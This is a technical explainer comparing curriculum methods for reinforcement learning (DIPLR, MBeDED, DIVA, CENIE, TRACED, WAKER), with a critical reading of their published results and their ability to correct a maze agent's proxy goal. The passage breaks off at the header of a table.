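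W(ρ₁, ρ₂) = ( min over ψ of E[ d(x, y)ᵖ ] )^(1/p)

ψ is a transport plan, which pairs each portion of ρ₁ with a destination in ρ₂, and d(x, y) is the distance between state-action pairs x and y. The exponent p is 1 in the corridor example.

A more familiar measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(ρ₁/ρ₂) over samples from ρ₁. Li and colleagues reject it because two levels may have no state-action pairs in common. In the corridor, the student never visits squares 1 and 6 on the second level, so the ratio's denominator is zero there and the divergence is infinite. It would be infinite however far apart the squares were. KL divergence also needs explicit probabilities, and swapping the two levels can change its value. The Wasserstein distance can be computed from samples and is the same in both directions.

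They also reject distances between level parameters, such as wall coordinates. In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot crosses terrain described by eight numbers, but the details are random, so two levels with identical numbers can differ considerably. The designer would also have to decide how to weigh a difference in the number of stair steps against a difference in pit size. And parameters leave out the student's route through the level, which the researchers wanted to compare.

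Level parameters do have one advantage for the corner-seeking mouse, because they include the cheese's coordinates whatever the mouse does. Moving the cheese can affect an occupancy distance only if the recorded state includes the cheese or the mouse changes its route.

### From distance to replay

DIPLR keeps most of robust PLR's loop and changes how the teacher ranks levels.

1. The generator fills the buffer with random levels, and the student plays each one.
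2. A fair coin decides between a new level and a replay. As in robust PLR, the student trains only on replays.
3. The algorithm discards the stored rollouts and the student plays every level in the buffer again. The distances depend on the current policy, so old rollouts would give outdated ones, but the refresh adds to the computing cost.
4. Each level's diversity score is its distance to the nearest other level in the buffer: D(θ) = minₖ W(θ, θₖ).
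5. The teacher ranks the levels once by diversity and once by positive value loss, turns each ranking into probabilities, and mixes them:

P_replay = w · P_diversity + (1 − w) · P_regret

6. A new level enters the buffer if its replay probability is higher than that of some stored level. The level with the lowest probability leaves.

Take three levels, A, B and C, with w = 0.5. A and B are near copies, 0.2 apart, and C is at least 3.0 from both. A and B therefore tie on diversity, and we break the tie in A's favour. A has the highest estimated regret and C the lowest. The temperature β is 1, as in the earlier three-level example.

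| Level | Distance to nearest | P_diversity | P_regret | P_replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.273 | 0.545 | 0.409 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.182 | 0.273 | 0.227 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.545 | 0.182 | 0.364 |

Regret alone would give C a probability of 0.182. The mixture doubles this to 0.364 and puts C ahead of B. At β = 0.3, C's probability would rise from 0.023 to 0.456. If C is a maze where the mouse has never found the cheese, and its estimated regret is therefore zero, this increase could keep it from being neglected. But C would get the same increase if it were just a maze with an odd arrangement of walls.

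In a real buffer of several thousand levels, the ten most distant levels share more than 99 per cent of the probability that comes from diversity when β = 0.3. A distinguishing level that ranks 200th for diversity therefore gains almost nothing. The nearest-level rule also penalises near-copies. If the buffer held a second maze almost identical to C, both would have a distance near 0 and would drop to the bottom of the ranking. This should happen less often in DIPLR than in ACCEL, because DIPLR has no editor.

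### Better transfer, with no test of the goal

Li and colleagues compared DIPLR with robust PLR, domain randomization, a teacher that minimizes the student's return, and PAIRED, the two-agent method of Dennis and colleagues. They left out ACCEL. They also ran a version with w = 1, which selects levels by diversity alone.

| Task | Training | Test levels | DIPLR | Diversity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
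| Minigrid (mazes) | 30,000 policy updates, about 250 million steps | 8 mazes designed by people | Better than robust PLR on all 8 | Matches or beats robust PLR overall |
| BipedalWalker | 30,000 updates, about 1 billion steps | 6 terrains | Better than every baseline on all 6 | Better than robust PLR on 5 of 6 |
| CarRacing | About 3,000 updates, 5.5 million steps | 4 tracks, 3 of them real Formula One circuits | Best overall | Learns about as quickly as DIPLR |

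The overall results come from 10 independent runs per method. In Minigrid, DIPLR outperformed robust PLR by more than 20 per cent, both in the average of the middle half of the runs and in how far the students fell short of a target score. The differences between methods were less clear in CarRacing, because robust PLR and domain randomization were already close to the best possible performance on two of the four tracks.

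Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025) later ran a harder version of the racing test in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*. Over 20 Formula One tracks and five runs, DIPLR's mean return was 499, against 392 for robust PLR and 214 for domain randomization. DIPLR had the higher mean on every track except Russia. The retest is not independent, because two of the three researchers had also worked on DIPLR, but it shows that the advantage extends beyond the four original tracks.

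A teacher that ignores regret can do as well as one that follows it, perhaps because varied practice is very useful. The competing score may also have been poor, since robust PLR used positive value loss, which Rutherford and colleagues showed to be noisy. The experiments can't separate these explanations because none of them compares diversity with true regret.

These results all measure zero-shot transfer and don't show which goal the students learned. The tasks also gave students little opportunity to learn a wrong one. In Minigrid the generator could put the goal anywhere, so "go to the goal" and "go to the corner" required different behaviour on most training levels. A student that solves more mazes under those conditions is a better navigator. Testing the learned goal would require running DIPLR on a distribution where the goal is nearly always in the same place.

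### Representative states

Most measures of environment diversity still capture surface features such as task descriptions, according to *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), a paper about training agents that handle images as well as text. Such measures may miss the variety in what a model learns. Two alternatives to DIPLR's distance show how much the choice of features to measure matters.

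MBeDED, from Li, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design*, summarizes each level by a small set of states. It first takes the states with the highest one-step prediction error, the δ in positive value loss. It then adds states one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the set's coverage of everything the student saw. A set R covers the visited states S well if this sum is high:

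F_rep(R) = Σ over s in S of max over s′ in R of k(s, s′)

The function k is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Finding the best set is impractical, but greedy selection achieves at least about 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

MBeDED scores a level's diversity by matching each of its representative states to the most similar one from the other levels, adding up the similarities and negating the total. A new level enters the buffer if it scores higher than the least diverse level there. Replay uses the same mixture as DIPLR, but replaces regret with *marginal benefit*, the student's return on a level after training on it minus its return before. A mouse that runs to the empty corner both before and after training has a marginal benefit of zero, so this score can miss a distinguishing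 level just as the regret estimators do.

The diversity score could detect it only if the student's observation included the cheese and the cheese carried enough weight in the comparison. Suppose an observation is a list of zeros and ones that marks 42 wall squares, one mouse square and one cheese square. Two observations that differ only in where the cheese is share 43 of 44 marks, so their similarity is 0.98, the same as if a single wall had moved. Two unrelated mazes share only about 10 wall squares by chance, which gives a similarity of about 0.25 wherever the cheese is. The score would therefore mostly measure differences in the walls.

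The prediction error at the empty corner is negative, which is a problem here as it was for positive value loss. The published formula keeps the sign, so ranking states from highest to lowest error would put the empty corner last. Ranking by the size of the error would be more likely to pick it out.

*Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023) describes an earlier version that had no prediction-error step. When the student sees only part of the maze, this version uses the network's internal memory in place of the observation. That could make a moved goal harder to detect. Tracking the cheese does little to help a network that has learned to run to the corner, so its memory could be nearly identical in two mazes with cheese in different places.

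Over five random seeds, MBeDED transferred better than other methods with a learned level generator on most BipedalWalker terrains, and better than domain randomization in Minigrid. The 2025 comparison left out robust PLR and ACCEL because their results varied so much between runs. The 2023 version included robust PLR, which the method beat on most terrains.

The diversity measurements help explain the gains. Without the diversity term, the learned generator tended to produce similar levels, and its buffer was the least diverse of those compared. With the term, its diversity rose to about that of random generation. Much of the benefit may therefore come from correcting the generator's repetitiveness, a problem that robust PLR doesn't have.

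### Features named by the designer

A designer can also state directly which differences matter. *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity* (Costales and Nikolaidis, 2024) does this with a system called DIVA. The designer names a few features of a level, and DIVA builds an archive, a grid with one cell for each combination of feature values. DIVA fills the archive by *quality-diversity* search, which makes random changes to stored levels, computes the features of each result and keeps one level per cell. The student doesn't have to play the levels during the search, so each attempt takes little compute. Training then draws levels from the archive in proportion to how common their features are in the target environment, which DIVA estimates from a small number of samples (100 by default).

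In GridNav, one of the tests, the student starts in the centre of a grid and has two attempts on each level to find a goal it can't see. Costales and Nikolaidis deliberately made varied goal positions hard to generate. They set the goal's row by adding up 24 numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, and scaling the total to the grid. If the numbers are random, the total has a standard deviation of only 4 on a scale from −24 to 24, so nearly all goals lie close to the middle row.

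DIVA used the goal's x and y coordinates as its features and filled the archive with goals all over the grid. Robust PLR and ACCEL did not find that variety during training, although they had 9.6 million steps for evaluating levels in addition to the 4.8 million training steps that every method used. DIVA's students had much higher returns and success rates over five seeds.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the corner maze. It shows that regret-based teachers can fail to find unusual goal positions when the generator rarely produces them, and that a search aimed at goal position can succeed. It doesn't show that DIVA corrected a proxy goal, because the students could not see the goal, and a low score could mean only that they had learned to search in the wrong rows.

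In the corner maze, an archive indexed by cheese position would have 169 cells, 168 of them for positions outside the corner. If the search filled every cell and the teacher sampled them evenly, more than 99 per cent of training levels would have the cheese outside the corner, an amplification of about 99 at an α of 0.01. However, DIVA samples according to its estimate of the target environment. If the designer took the 100 feature samples from the ordinary training mazes, about 99 of them would have the cheese in the corner, and the teacher would mostly select corner levels. DIVA therefore needs both the right features and a sample of target values in which the cheese position varies.

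A designer who knew to supply both would already suspect the proxy goal, and would know enough to write ACCEL's unrestricted edit, which could put the cheese anywhere. If the designer instead chose wall density and path length, the archive would contain many kinds of maze, but the search would vary the cheese's position only by chance.

Regret can compensate for some errors in the choice of features. In a racing task, Costales and Nikolaidis combined DIVA with robust PLR's scores. The combination made no significant difference when the archive's features were well chosen, but with slightly worse features it raised performance to about the level reached with the well-chosen ones. The worse set still included the most useful feature, the total change in angle along the track, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the designer leaves that feature out.

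In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) decided against quality-diversity search because it takes a lot of computation and, in their view, has to be repeated as the student changes. The second objection applies less to DIVA, whose features don't depend on the student. Their own system, SHED, gives the teacher the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels, built by dividing each parameter's range into intervals and sampling combinations. If the cheese's coordinates were among the parameters, many evaluation levels would have the cheese away from the corner, and the scores given to the teacher would reflect the mouse's failures there. As with DIVA, this works only if the designer has made the cheese's position adjustable.

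### Different from what?

DIPLR measures how far a level is from the others in the buffer, whose contents change during training. Teoh and colleagues object that this ignores what the student has already practised. Suppose the student trains on spiral mazes for 50 million steps and the teacher then drops them all from the buffer. The next spiral maze will be far from every stored level, so DIPLR will rank it near the top for diversity, even though the student has seen thousands like it.

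The objection is sound if the aim is to avoid wasted practice. But a short memory could sometimes improve the goal the agent learns. If mazes with cheese in the middle left the buffer and the mouse drifted back to running to the corner, a new maze of that kind could again count as unusual and be selected for training. DIPLR cannot distinguish this case from the spiral mazes, because it keeps no record of past training. Teoh and colleagues' alternative, CENIE, compares each new rollout with a stored sample of states and actions from earlier training levels.

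## Novelty measured by state-action coverage

CENIE (Coverage-based Evaluation of Novelty In Environment) scores a level by how much the student's experience on it differs from the student's experience on recent training levels. It fits a single statistical model to the recent experience and computes how likely the new experience is under that model, whereas DIPLR compares levels with one another.

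Teoh and colleagues also wanted to avoid the weaknesses of two older systems. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) compares a level's parameters with those of its nearest neighbours among earlier levels, so the result depends on the designer's choice of parameters. Enhanced POET has a population of agents play each level, ranks them by return, and treats two levels as different when the rankings differ. If some agents chased the cheese and others went to the corner, this method could pick out a distinguishing level, because moving the cheese would change the ranking. But Enhanced POET requires training many agents, whereas CENIE needs only one.

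### A model of recent experience

CENIE can run on top of robust PLR or ACCEL. It adds a store of state-action pairs, separate from the level buffer.

1. The generator fills the level buffer with random levels. The student plays each one, and the pairs from these rollouts go into the store.
2. Each time the student trains on a replayed level, the algorithm adds the new pairs and removes the oldest, so the store covers only the last 32 levels. Levels that the student plays without training on them don't enter it.
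3. The algorithm fits ten models to the store, with 6 to 15 components each, and keeps the one with the best-separated clusters.
4. When the student plays a new or edited level, the algorithm computes the level's novelty under that model, along with its positive value loss.
5. The teacher ranks the levels once by novelty and once by positive value loss, then mixes the two sets of replay probabilities with weight w, as in DIPLR. The main experiments all use w = 0.5.

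Unlike DIPLR, CENIE doesn't replay the whole buffer to refresh its scores, so a stored level keeps its novelty score until the student next plays it, even if similar levels have since filled the buffer.

The model is a *Gaussian mixture*, which describes data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, or components:

p(x) = Σₖ cₖ · N(x; μₖ, Sₖ)

Here x is a state-action pair, cₖ is component k's share of the mixture, μₖ is its centre, and Sₖ describes its spread in each direction. To fit the mixture, the algorithm estimates the probability that each pair belongs to each component. It then recomputes the shares, centres and spreads from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the parameters hardly change.

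Teoh and colleagues choose how many components to keep using the *silhouette score*. For each pair, let a be the average distance to the other pairs in its cluster and b the average distance to the pairs in the nearest other cluster. The pair's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the score is the average over all pairs. A pair with a = 1 and b = 8 has a silhouette of 0.875 and lies well inside its cluster, while a pair with a value near 0 lies on a border between clusters. They avoided a more common criterion that penalizes extra components because the penalty could lead the model to merge separate clusters, and novelty lies in the sparse regions around those clusters.

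A level's novelty is the average negative log-likelihood of the n pairs in the student's rollout:

Novelty(θ) = −(1/n) · Σₜ log p(xₜ)

Suppose each pair is a single number, the student's position in a corridor. Past experience forms two equal components, centred on positions 2 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. On level A the student visits positions 2, 3 and 10, which contribute 1.61, 2.11 and 1.61, so the novelty is 1.78. On level B it visits 2, 3 and 6. Position 6 is four standard deviations from both centres and contributes 8.92, which raises the novelty to 4.21.

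Because the score is an average, a brief visit to an unfamiliar place has little effect. If the student spent one step in 100 at position 6 and the other 99 in places as familiar as those on level A, the novelty would be only 1.85.

The mixture also measures distance relative to past variation. Moving 4 units from the centre of a component adds 8 to the negative log-likelihood if the component's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.5 if it is 4. This could help distinguish levels. In the corner maze, the walls change constantly and the cheese rarely moves, so a moved cheese could count for far more than a moved wall, whereas MBeDED's similarity score would count the two the same. But the cheese can affect the mixture's score only if the recorded state includes it.

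### What counts as a state

Teoh and colleagues chose a different state for each domain.

| Domain | What the student receives | State in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | A 5-by-5 view of a 15-by-15 maze | The hidden state of the student's recurrent network, which carries its memory |
| BipedalWalker | 24 readings from joints, ground contacts and distance sensors | The same 24 readings |
| CarRacing | A 96-by-96 colour image | Features that an image network extracts from it |

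The BipedalWalker readings leave out the robot's coordinates, so novelty there comes from unusual movements and terrain, not from unusual places.

In the other two domains, the novelty formula does not use reward, but reward can still affect the score through the network that produces the state. As in the early version of MBeDED, a mouse that has learned the proxy goal of seeking the corner may have much the same hidden state wherever the cheese is, so the novelty score could miss differences in the cheese's position. Teoh and colleagues suggest using states from a separate generative model of the environment. That model would have to reproduce what the student sees, so its states might represent the cheese even if the student ignored it.

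The student's behaviour could still reveal a distinguishing level. Suppose the state is the mouse's position, and reaching the cheese ends the episode. On ordinary levels the cheese is in the corner, so the episode ends when the mouse arrives and it never spends time there. On a distinguishing level it could stay in the empty corner until time runs out. Most of its rollout would then consist of unfamiliar state-action pairs, so novelty would be high even though all the regret estimates were about zero.

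However, a maze with no route to the cheese also produces long, unusual rollouts. In Cheese in the Corner at α = 0.001, such mazes outnumber the distinguishing levels by 180 to 1.

Novelty can cause the same problem when an agent picks its own goals for exploration. *SUN* (2026) combines novelty with a measure of whether the agent can reach the goal, and chooses unreachable goals about one-eighth as often as novelty alone. But that measure depends on the value function of the agent's current policy. A mouse that always runs to the corner never reaches cheese in the middle of the floor, so a similar filter would probably reject the distinguishing levels along with the impossible ones.

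### A memory of 32 levels

CENIE's short store weakens Teoh and colleagues' objection to DIPLR about the spiral mazes. The store would lose its last spiral after 32 replays of other levels, whereas DIPLR compares each level with a buffer of several thousand. Each of the 30,000 policy updates in the maze experiments used 32 parallel rollouts, so if each rollout was on a different level, the store covered only the most recent update.

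Teoh and colleagues limited the window because a student can lose skills it no longer practises, and they wanted levels that exercise those skills to count as novel again.

If 1 per cent of replayed levels are distinguishing, the last 32 levels will include none of them about 72 per cent of the time, and the next one would then look as new as the first. If the share rose to 10 per cent, the last 32 would include about three on average. The mixture could then give them their own component, and their novelty would fall. Novelty should therefore favour distinguishing levels most strongly when they are rarest in the replayed set, and less as they become common. Whether this effect would weaken too early depends on the share the task requires, which was about 10 per cent for domain randomization in Cheese in the Corner.

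### Gains in mazes, walking and racing

Teoh and colleagues compared each method over five runs. In Minigrid, with about 250 million training steps, adding novelty to robust PLR improved its solve rate on seven of eight human-designed mazes. Adding it to ACCEL improved the results on all eight.

The same students then attempted 51-by-51 mazes, far larger than any they had trained on. Robust PLR solved under 10 per cent of them without novelty and close to 50 per cent with it, about the same as ACCEL. Adding novelty to ACCEL made little difference on this test.

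The size of the gain is uncertain because baseline results vary so much between studies. Cho, Im and colleagues (*TRACED*, 2025) ran robust PLR and ACCEL on mazes of the same size and got solve rates of 19 and 20 per cent, with standard errors of 8 to 9 points over ten runs. Their robust PLR students solved about twice as many mazes as those of Teoh and colleagues, with about a third as many training steps, but their ACCEL students solved far fewer than Teoh's.

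In BipedalWalker, novelty improved both methods on five of the six test terrains and made no clear difference on the sixth. Teoh and colleagues also looked at which levels the teacher replayed, calling a level challenging if it exceeded two of their thresholds for stump height, pit width, ground roughness and stair height. ACCEL mostly replayed levels that exceeded one or none, while ACCEL with novelty replayed challenging levels increasingly often as training went on.

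Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that ACCEL's editor can produce hard levels that the regret ranking leaves unused. If so, novelty would bring up available levels that the ranking misses, as a search for distinguishing levels requires. But Cho and colleagues found no challenging levels in ACCEL's buffer in the same domain, even after 20,000 updates. They used a quarter as many parallel workers, so the runs are not directly comparable. Still, novelty may have changed which levels the editor went on to produce, as well as which stored levels the teacher replayed.

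Teoh and colleagues projected the state-action pairs from BipedalWalker onto a two-dimensional map, divided the map into cells and counted the occupied ones to measure how much of the state-action space the students had visited.

| Method | Cells visited with regret alone | Cells visited with regret and novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| ACCEL | 42.5% | 47.6% |

The projection method, t-SNE, keeps similar state-action pairs close together but doesn't preserve areas. The percentages are therefore a better guide to which method covered more than to how much more it covered. The published map also shows only one run.

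The CarRacing results come from the 20-track test in which DIPLR beat robust PLR. Jiang and colleagues had earlier used the same tracks, with ten runs per method and nearly the same amount of training.

| Method | Mean return, Teoh and colleagues | Mean return, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 214 ± 115 | 341 ± 22 |
| Robust PLR (regret alone) | 392 ± 28 | 534 ± 7 |
| Novelty alone | 465 ± 42 | not tested |
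| DIPLR | 499 ± 20 | not tested |
| Regret and novelty, w = 0.5 | 553 ± 32 | not tested |

The mixture scored 161 points higher than regret alone in the same study, but only 19 points higher than robust PLR had scored in the earlier study. Robust PLR's lead over domain randomization was similar in both studies, at 178 and 193 points, so something in the newer set-up may have lowered the scores of both methods. The small gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Teoh and colleagues used a weak baseline.

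The mixture's lead over DIPLR is less certain. If the margins are standard errors, the gap of 54 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The mixture had the higher mean on 15 of the 20 tracks, but China, Monaco and the USA account for about 60 per cent of the total gap.

No public code was available for CENIE, so Cho and colleagues estimated its scores in their BipedalWalker comparison by multiplying their own ACCEL scores by the ratio between ACCEL and CENIE in the original results. The comparison is therefore not an independent test of CENIE.

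As with DIPLR, these results measure zero-shot transfer in tasks without a proxy goal, so they don't show which goal the students had learned.

### Low regret and high novelty

Teoh and colleagues also examined the buffer of robust PLR with novelty at several points during training in Minigrid. They compared levels that were among the ten lowest for estimated regret and the ten highest for novelty with levels that were among the ten lowest for both. Judging by eye, they found the high-novelty mazes complex and varied, while many of the low-novelty ones were simple and almost empty.

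This is the closest the CENIE experiments come to the question of distinguishing levels. Novelty and estimated regret measure different things, so a teacher that uses both can replay a level that regret alone would discard.

But the experiment did not show that the high-novelty mazes were distinguishing, because it had no proxy goal that they could separate from the intended one. These mazes stood out for their complicated layouts. In the corner maze, a complicated layout with the cheese still in the corner would teach the mouse to navigate better but leave its goal unchanged. A nearly empty maze with the cheese in the middle would be a distinguishing level, but if novelty mostly tracked wall complexity, it could rank this maze lower.

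"Low regret" here means low positive value loss, which can arise in at least three ways. The student may have mastered the maze, the maze may be impossible, or the student may always fail a solvable maze and have learned to expect no reward. True regret would be high only in the third case, and a high novelty score doesn't show which case applies. We also can't tell from the pictures how many of the selected mazes the student could already solve.

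The examples also don't show how common such levels are in a buffer of 4,000. Levels enter that buffer based on their mixed score, so a level with very low regret usually needs high novelty to stay. Some such levels would therefore collect there even if regret and novelty were unrelated.

The same comparison in Cheese in the Corner would be more informative. An experimenter could take the levels with the lowest estimated regret, split them by novelty, and count how many in each half have the cheese outside the corner. A much higher count in the high-novelty half would be direct evidence that selecting for novelty finds distinguishing levels that selecting for regret misses.

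### When novelty helps less

Teoh and colleagues also selected levels by novelty alone, with w = 1. The results depended on the domain and on the method they added novelty to.

| Domain | Novelty alone against robust PLR | Novelty alone against ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | Better on 6 of 8 mazes | Slightly worse: 2 wins, 4 losses, 2 ties |
| BipedalWalker | About equal | Worse |
| CarRacing | Better, 465 against 392 | Not tested |

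They suggest that exploration matters more in Minigrid, where the student gets a reward only at the goal, than in BipedalWalker, where it gets rewards as it walks. That would fit the cheese mazes, which also reward the student only at the end. CarRacing is an exception, because novelty alone still did better there despite the frequent rewards. In both domains where they tested ACCEL, novelty compared less favourably with ACCEL than with robust PLR. This is probably because ACCEL raises difficulty gradually by making small edits to high-regret levels, and selecting by novelty alone may disrupt that progression.

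An earlier version of the method, GENIE, seemed to give the opposite result, but it used novelty to choose which levels to edit, while the later test used novelty to choose which levels to replay. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2024), in *Unifying Regret and State-Action Space Coverage for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, reported that GENIE beat ACCEL by more than 30 per cent in BipedalWalker, and that novelty alone did about as well as an equal mixture of novelty and regret.

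GENIE edits the levels with the lowest novelty, which could make it worse at finding distinguishing levels. ACCEL succeeded in the cheese mazes by copying distinguishing levels. If these levels scored high for novelty, GENIE would edit ordinary corner mazes instead, and the standard edits would only produce more corner mazes.

Wider coverage doesn't guarantee better transfer either. In BipedalWalker, robust PLR with novelty visited the largest share of the map, at 55.3 per cent, but its students did worse on the test terrains than ACCEL's, which visited only 42.5 per cent. Teoh and colleagues attribute this to ACCEL starting with easy levels and adding difficulty in small steps. So the order of the levels can matter more than the variety of experience, even for general skill. Coverage is an even less reliable guide to the learned goal, because a mouse can visit every square of thousands of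 mazes and still head for the corner each time.

In Teoh and colleagues' CarRacing experiments, the levels in the buffer had about the same total estimated regret with w = 0.5 as with regret alone, or slightly more. *SPADE* (2026) cites CENIE for the finding that novelty and regret support each other. Teoh and colleagues attribute this to the critic's predictions being less reliable where the student has little experience, which makes positive value loss high there.

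If that is correct, novelty and positive value loss partly favour the same levels. This helps find levels with high estimated regret, but it makes novelty less likely to pick out levels that the estimate misses. Equal totals can still come from quite different sets of levels, and Teoh and colleagues did not report how far the two buffers overlapped. The explanation also doesn't cover the mouse in the empty corner, where positive value loss discards the critic's negative errors. Novelty could still be high on that level, provided the state records something unusual about the corner.

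## Errors and disagreement in predicting the next state

CENIE scores a level highly when its situations are rare in the student's recent experience. A teacher can also train a model to predict what happens next, and favour levels where the predictions are poor. The two signals can differ, because a mouse may know exactly where its next step will take it in an unfamiliar corridor, and a familiar room may contain something that changes at random.

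TRACED, from Cho and colleagues, extends ACCEL by adding prediction error to the regret estimate. Two other systems choose environments by how much several predictive models disagree.

### Prediction error as part of regret

TRACED starts from the regret of taking action a in state s when the best action is a*:

Regret(s, a) = [V*(s) − V̂(s)] + [r(s, a*) − r(s, a)] + γ[E V̂(s″) − E V^π(s′)]

V* is the true value of playing optimally, V̂ is a learned estimate of it, and V^π is the value under the student's policy. The state s″ is the one a learned model predicts after a*, and s′ is the one that actually follows a. The first bracket is the error in the value estimate, the second is the immediate loss of reward, and the third is a difference in future value.

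Cho and colleagues argue that positive value loss covers only the first bracket, while errors in the learned model affect the third. They train a recurrent network to predict the student's next observation from the current one and the action, and add its average loss L to the score:

Score = PVL + w · (1/T) Σₜ L(sₜ, aₜ)

Here w is a multiplier and can exceed 1. It was 1.0 in the mazes and 1.5 in BipedalWalker. The score has no term for the second bracket.

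The mathematical argument for this score has a gap, so the support for TRACED has to come from its experiments. Cho and colleagues prove that errors in the model can shift the predicted value of the next state by at most a constant times the loss, and conclude that adding the loss, with the right weight, reduces the worst-case error of the regret estimate. But the actual shift may be far smaller than this limit. For example, if a picture on the wall changes colour at random, the loss is high but the value of the next state stays the same, so adding the loss moves the estimate away from the true regret.

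### Credit for progress on other levels

TRACED also rewards a level for helping the student elsewhere. Let Dⱼ(k) be the latest score of level j at round k. The *Co-Learnability* of level i, which the student trained on in round k, is the average fall in score over the n levels replayed in the next round:

CLᵢ(k) = (1/n) Σⱼ [Dⱼ(k) − Dⱼ(k+1)]

If one replayed level falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and another rises from 0.30 to 0.32, level i gets a credit of 0.04. The teacher multiplies this credit by a separate weight, adds it to the level's score and ranks the levels by the total.

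The right-hand side doesn't depend on i, so all levels trained in the same round get the same credit. Cho and colleagues describe the measure as a substitute that takes less computation than working out each level's own contribution. When they had a copy of the agent replay the same levels in the next round, the old and new credits had a correlation of 0.40.

Co-Learnability could even penalize a distinguishing level for being useful. Suppose practice on one such level teaches the mouse to look for the cheese, and it begins to find cheese on others. Positive value loss on those other levels would rise from zero, so the level it practised on would get negative credit.

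### Results in mazes and on rough terrain

Cho and colleagues tested students on 12 unseen mazes, with ten runs per method, and on six BipedalWalker terrains, with five runs. The maximum return in BipedalWalker is 300.

| Method | Mazes solved, 10,000 updates | Mazes solved, 20,000 updates | Walker return, 10,000 updates | Walker return, 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 23% | 41% | 3 | −2 |
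| Robust PLR | 45% | 65% | 6 | −2 |
| ACCEL | 54% | 60% | 50 | 63 |
| ACCEL with CENIE (estimated) | not tested | not tested | 64 | 76 |
| TRACED | 66% | not reported | 90 | not reported |

TRACED was clearly ahead at 10,000 updates. In the mazes, robust PLR caught up when trained for twice as long. The researchers stopped TRACED at 10,000 updates because, in a single run of 45,000, its solve rate peaked early and then fluctuated, as ACCEL's did. The results therefore show that TRACED learns faster, but not whether its lead lasts.

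TRACED also made levels harder sooner. By 10,000 updates, about 15 per cent of the levels in its BipedalWalker buffer exceeded at least two of the difficulty thresholds, while ACCEL's buffer had no such levels. In the mazes, the number of walls and the length of the shortest route both grew faster than under ACCEL. Adding prediction error alone to ACCEL, without Co-Learnability, had almost the same effect.

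The ablations (tests that remove one part at a time) give conflicting results on whether prediction error or Co-Learnability matters more. In one set of maze runs, removing prediction error cut the solve rate from 70 to 40 per cent, while removing Co-Learnability cut it to 65 per cent. In another set, the researchers reduced each weight to zero in turn, which should be the same test according to the published formula. The solve rate was 60 per cent without prediction error and 50 per cent without Co-Learnability. Each set had only five runs, so chance may explain the reversal.

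With w at 100, the score consisted almost entirely of prediction error, and the solve rate fell to 7 per cent. Prediction error seems useful when given a small weight but works poorly by itself, whereas novelty alone had matched or beaten robust PLR in mazes.

All of this is evidence about general performance, since these mazes also placed the goal at random.

### How much the comparison with CENIE shows

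TRACED's mean return in BipedalWalker was higher after 10,000 updates than CENIE's after 20,000, but the CENIE figure is only an estimate. It was scaled from the new ACCEL returns by the ratio that Teoh and colleagues had reported.

Ratios work badly for returns that can be negative. Suppose ACCEL scored 10 and CENIE 20 in the original experiment. If ACCEL scored −40 in the new one, applying the same ratio would give CENIE −80 and turn an improvement into a loss. ACCEL's returns were negative on three of the six terrains.

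Most of TRACED's lead also comes from one terrain. On Stump, where the robot has to get over tall blocks, TRACED averaged 34 with a standard error of 55, and the estimate for CENIE at 20,000 updates was −46. On the other five terrains, TRACED averaged 101 and CENIE 100. If the estimates are roughly right, TRACED matched CENIE in half the updates on those five, but the comparison is weak evidence about whether prediction error is a better signal than novelty.

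### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching a television that shows random static, because no amount of practice makes the next frame predictable. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*. A teacher that selects levels by prediction error would likewise keep replaying those that contain static. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their signal can become noisy when the environment is highly random.

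Disagreement among several models can avoid the problem. Take one pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step, and five models that predict its value:

| Stage | The five predictions | Average squared error | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Late | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |

When a pixel is randomly 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, which always misses by 0.5, so the average squared error can't fall below 0.25. The variance between the models' predictions can fall to almost nothing as the models learn to predict 0.5. But low variance doesn't prove that the predictions are right, because five models trained on the same narrow experience can all make the same mistake.

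A restricted view can have the same effect as random noise, even when nothing in the maze is random. TRACED's student sees only a 5-by-5 patch, so a step forward can reveal squares that the model cannot predict. If the model predicts that these squares are empty, each wall causes an error, and a maze with 60 walls produces about six times as many errors as one with 10. This may partly explain why prediction error filled TRACED's mazes with walls so quickly.

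### Choosing environments by disagreement

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) introduced WAKER, a system that selects environments by disagreement alone. It trains a *world model*, a network that predicts how an environment responds to actions. The agent first explores without reward. Later it receives a reward function and learns a policy inside the world model, without collecting more data.

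Rigter and colleagues link this to regret. If a policy is optimal inside the model for a given reward function, its regret in the real environment satisfies:

Regret ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² · (average model error)

The error runs from 0 to 1 and is averaged over the states that an ideal explorer would visit in search of errors. The bound holds for every reward function, provided that the model's internal state captures everything relevant, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is 39,600 and no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when the average error is below about 0.0025.

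Since the true error is unknown, WAKER uses the variance between an ensemble's predictions instead. It chooses a random environment 20 per cent of the time and otherwise favours those with high disagreement. The table compares it with random choice and with a schedule that experts weighted by hand towards complex environments. Each score is the average over the worst 10 of 100 test environments, for five runs.

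| Task | Random choice | Weighted by hand | WAKER |
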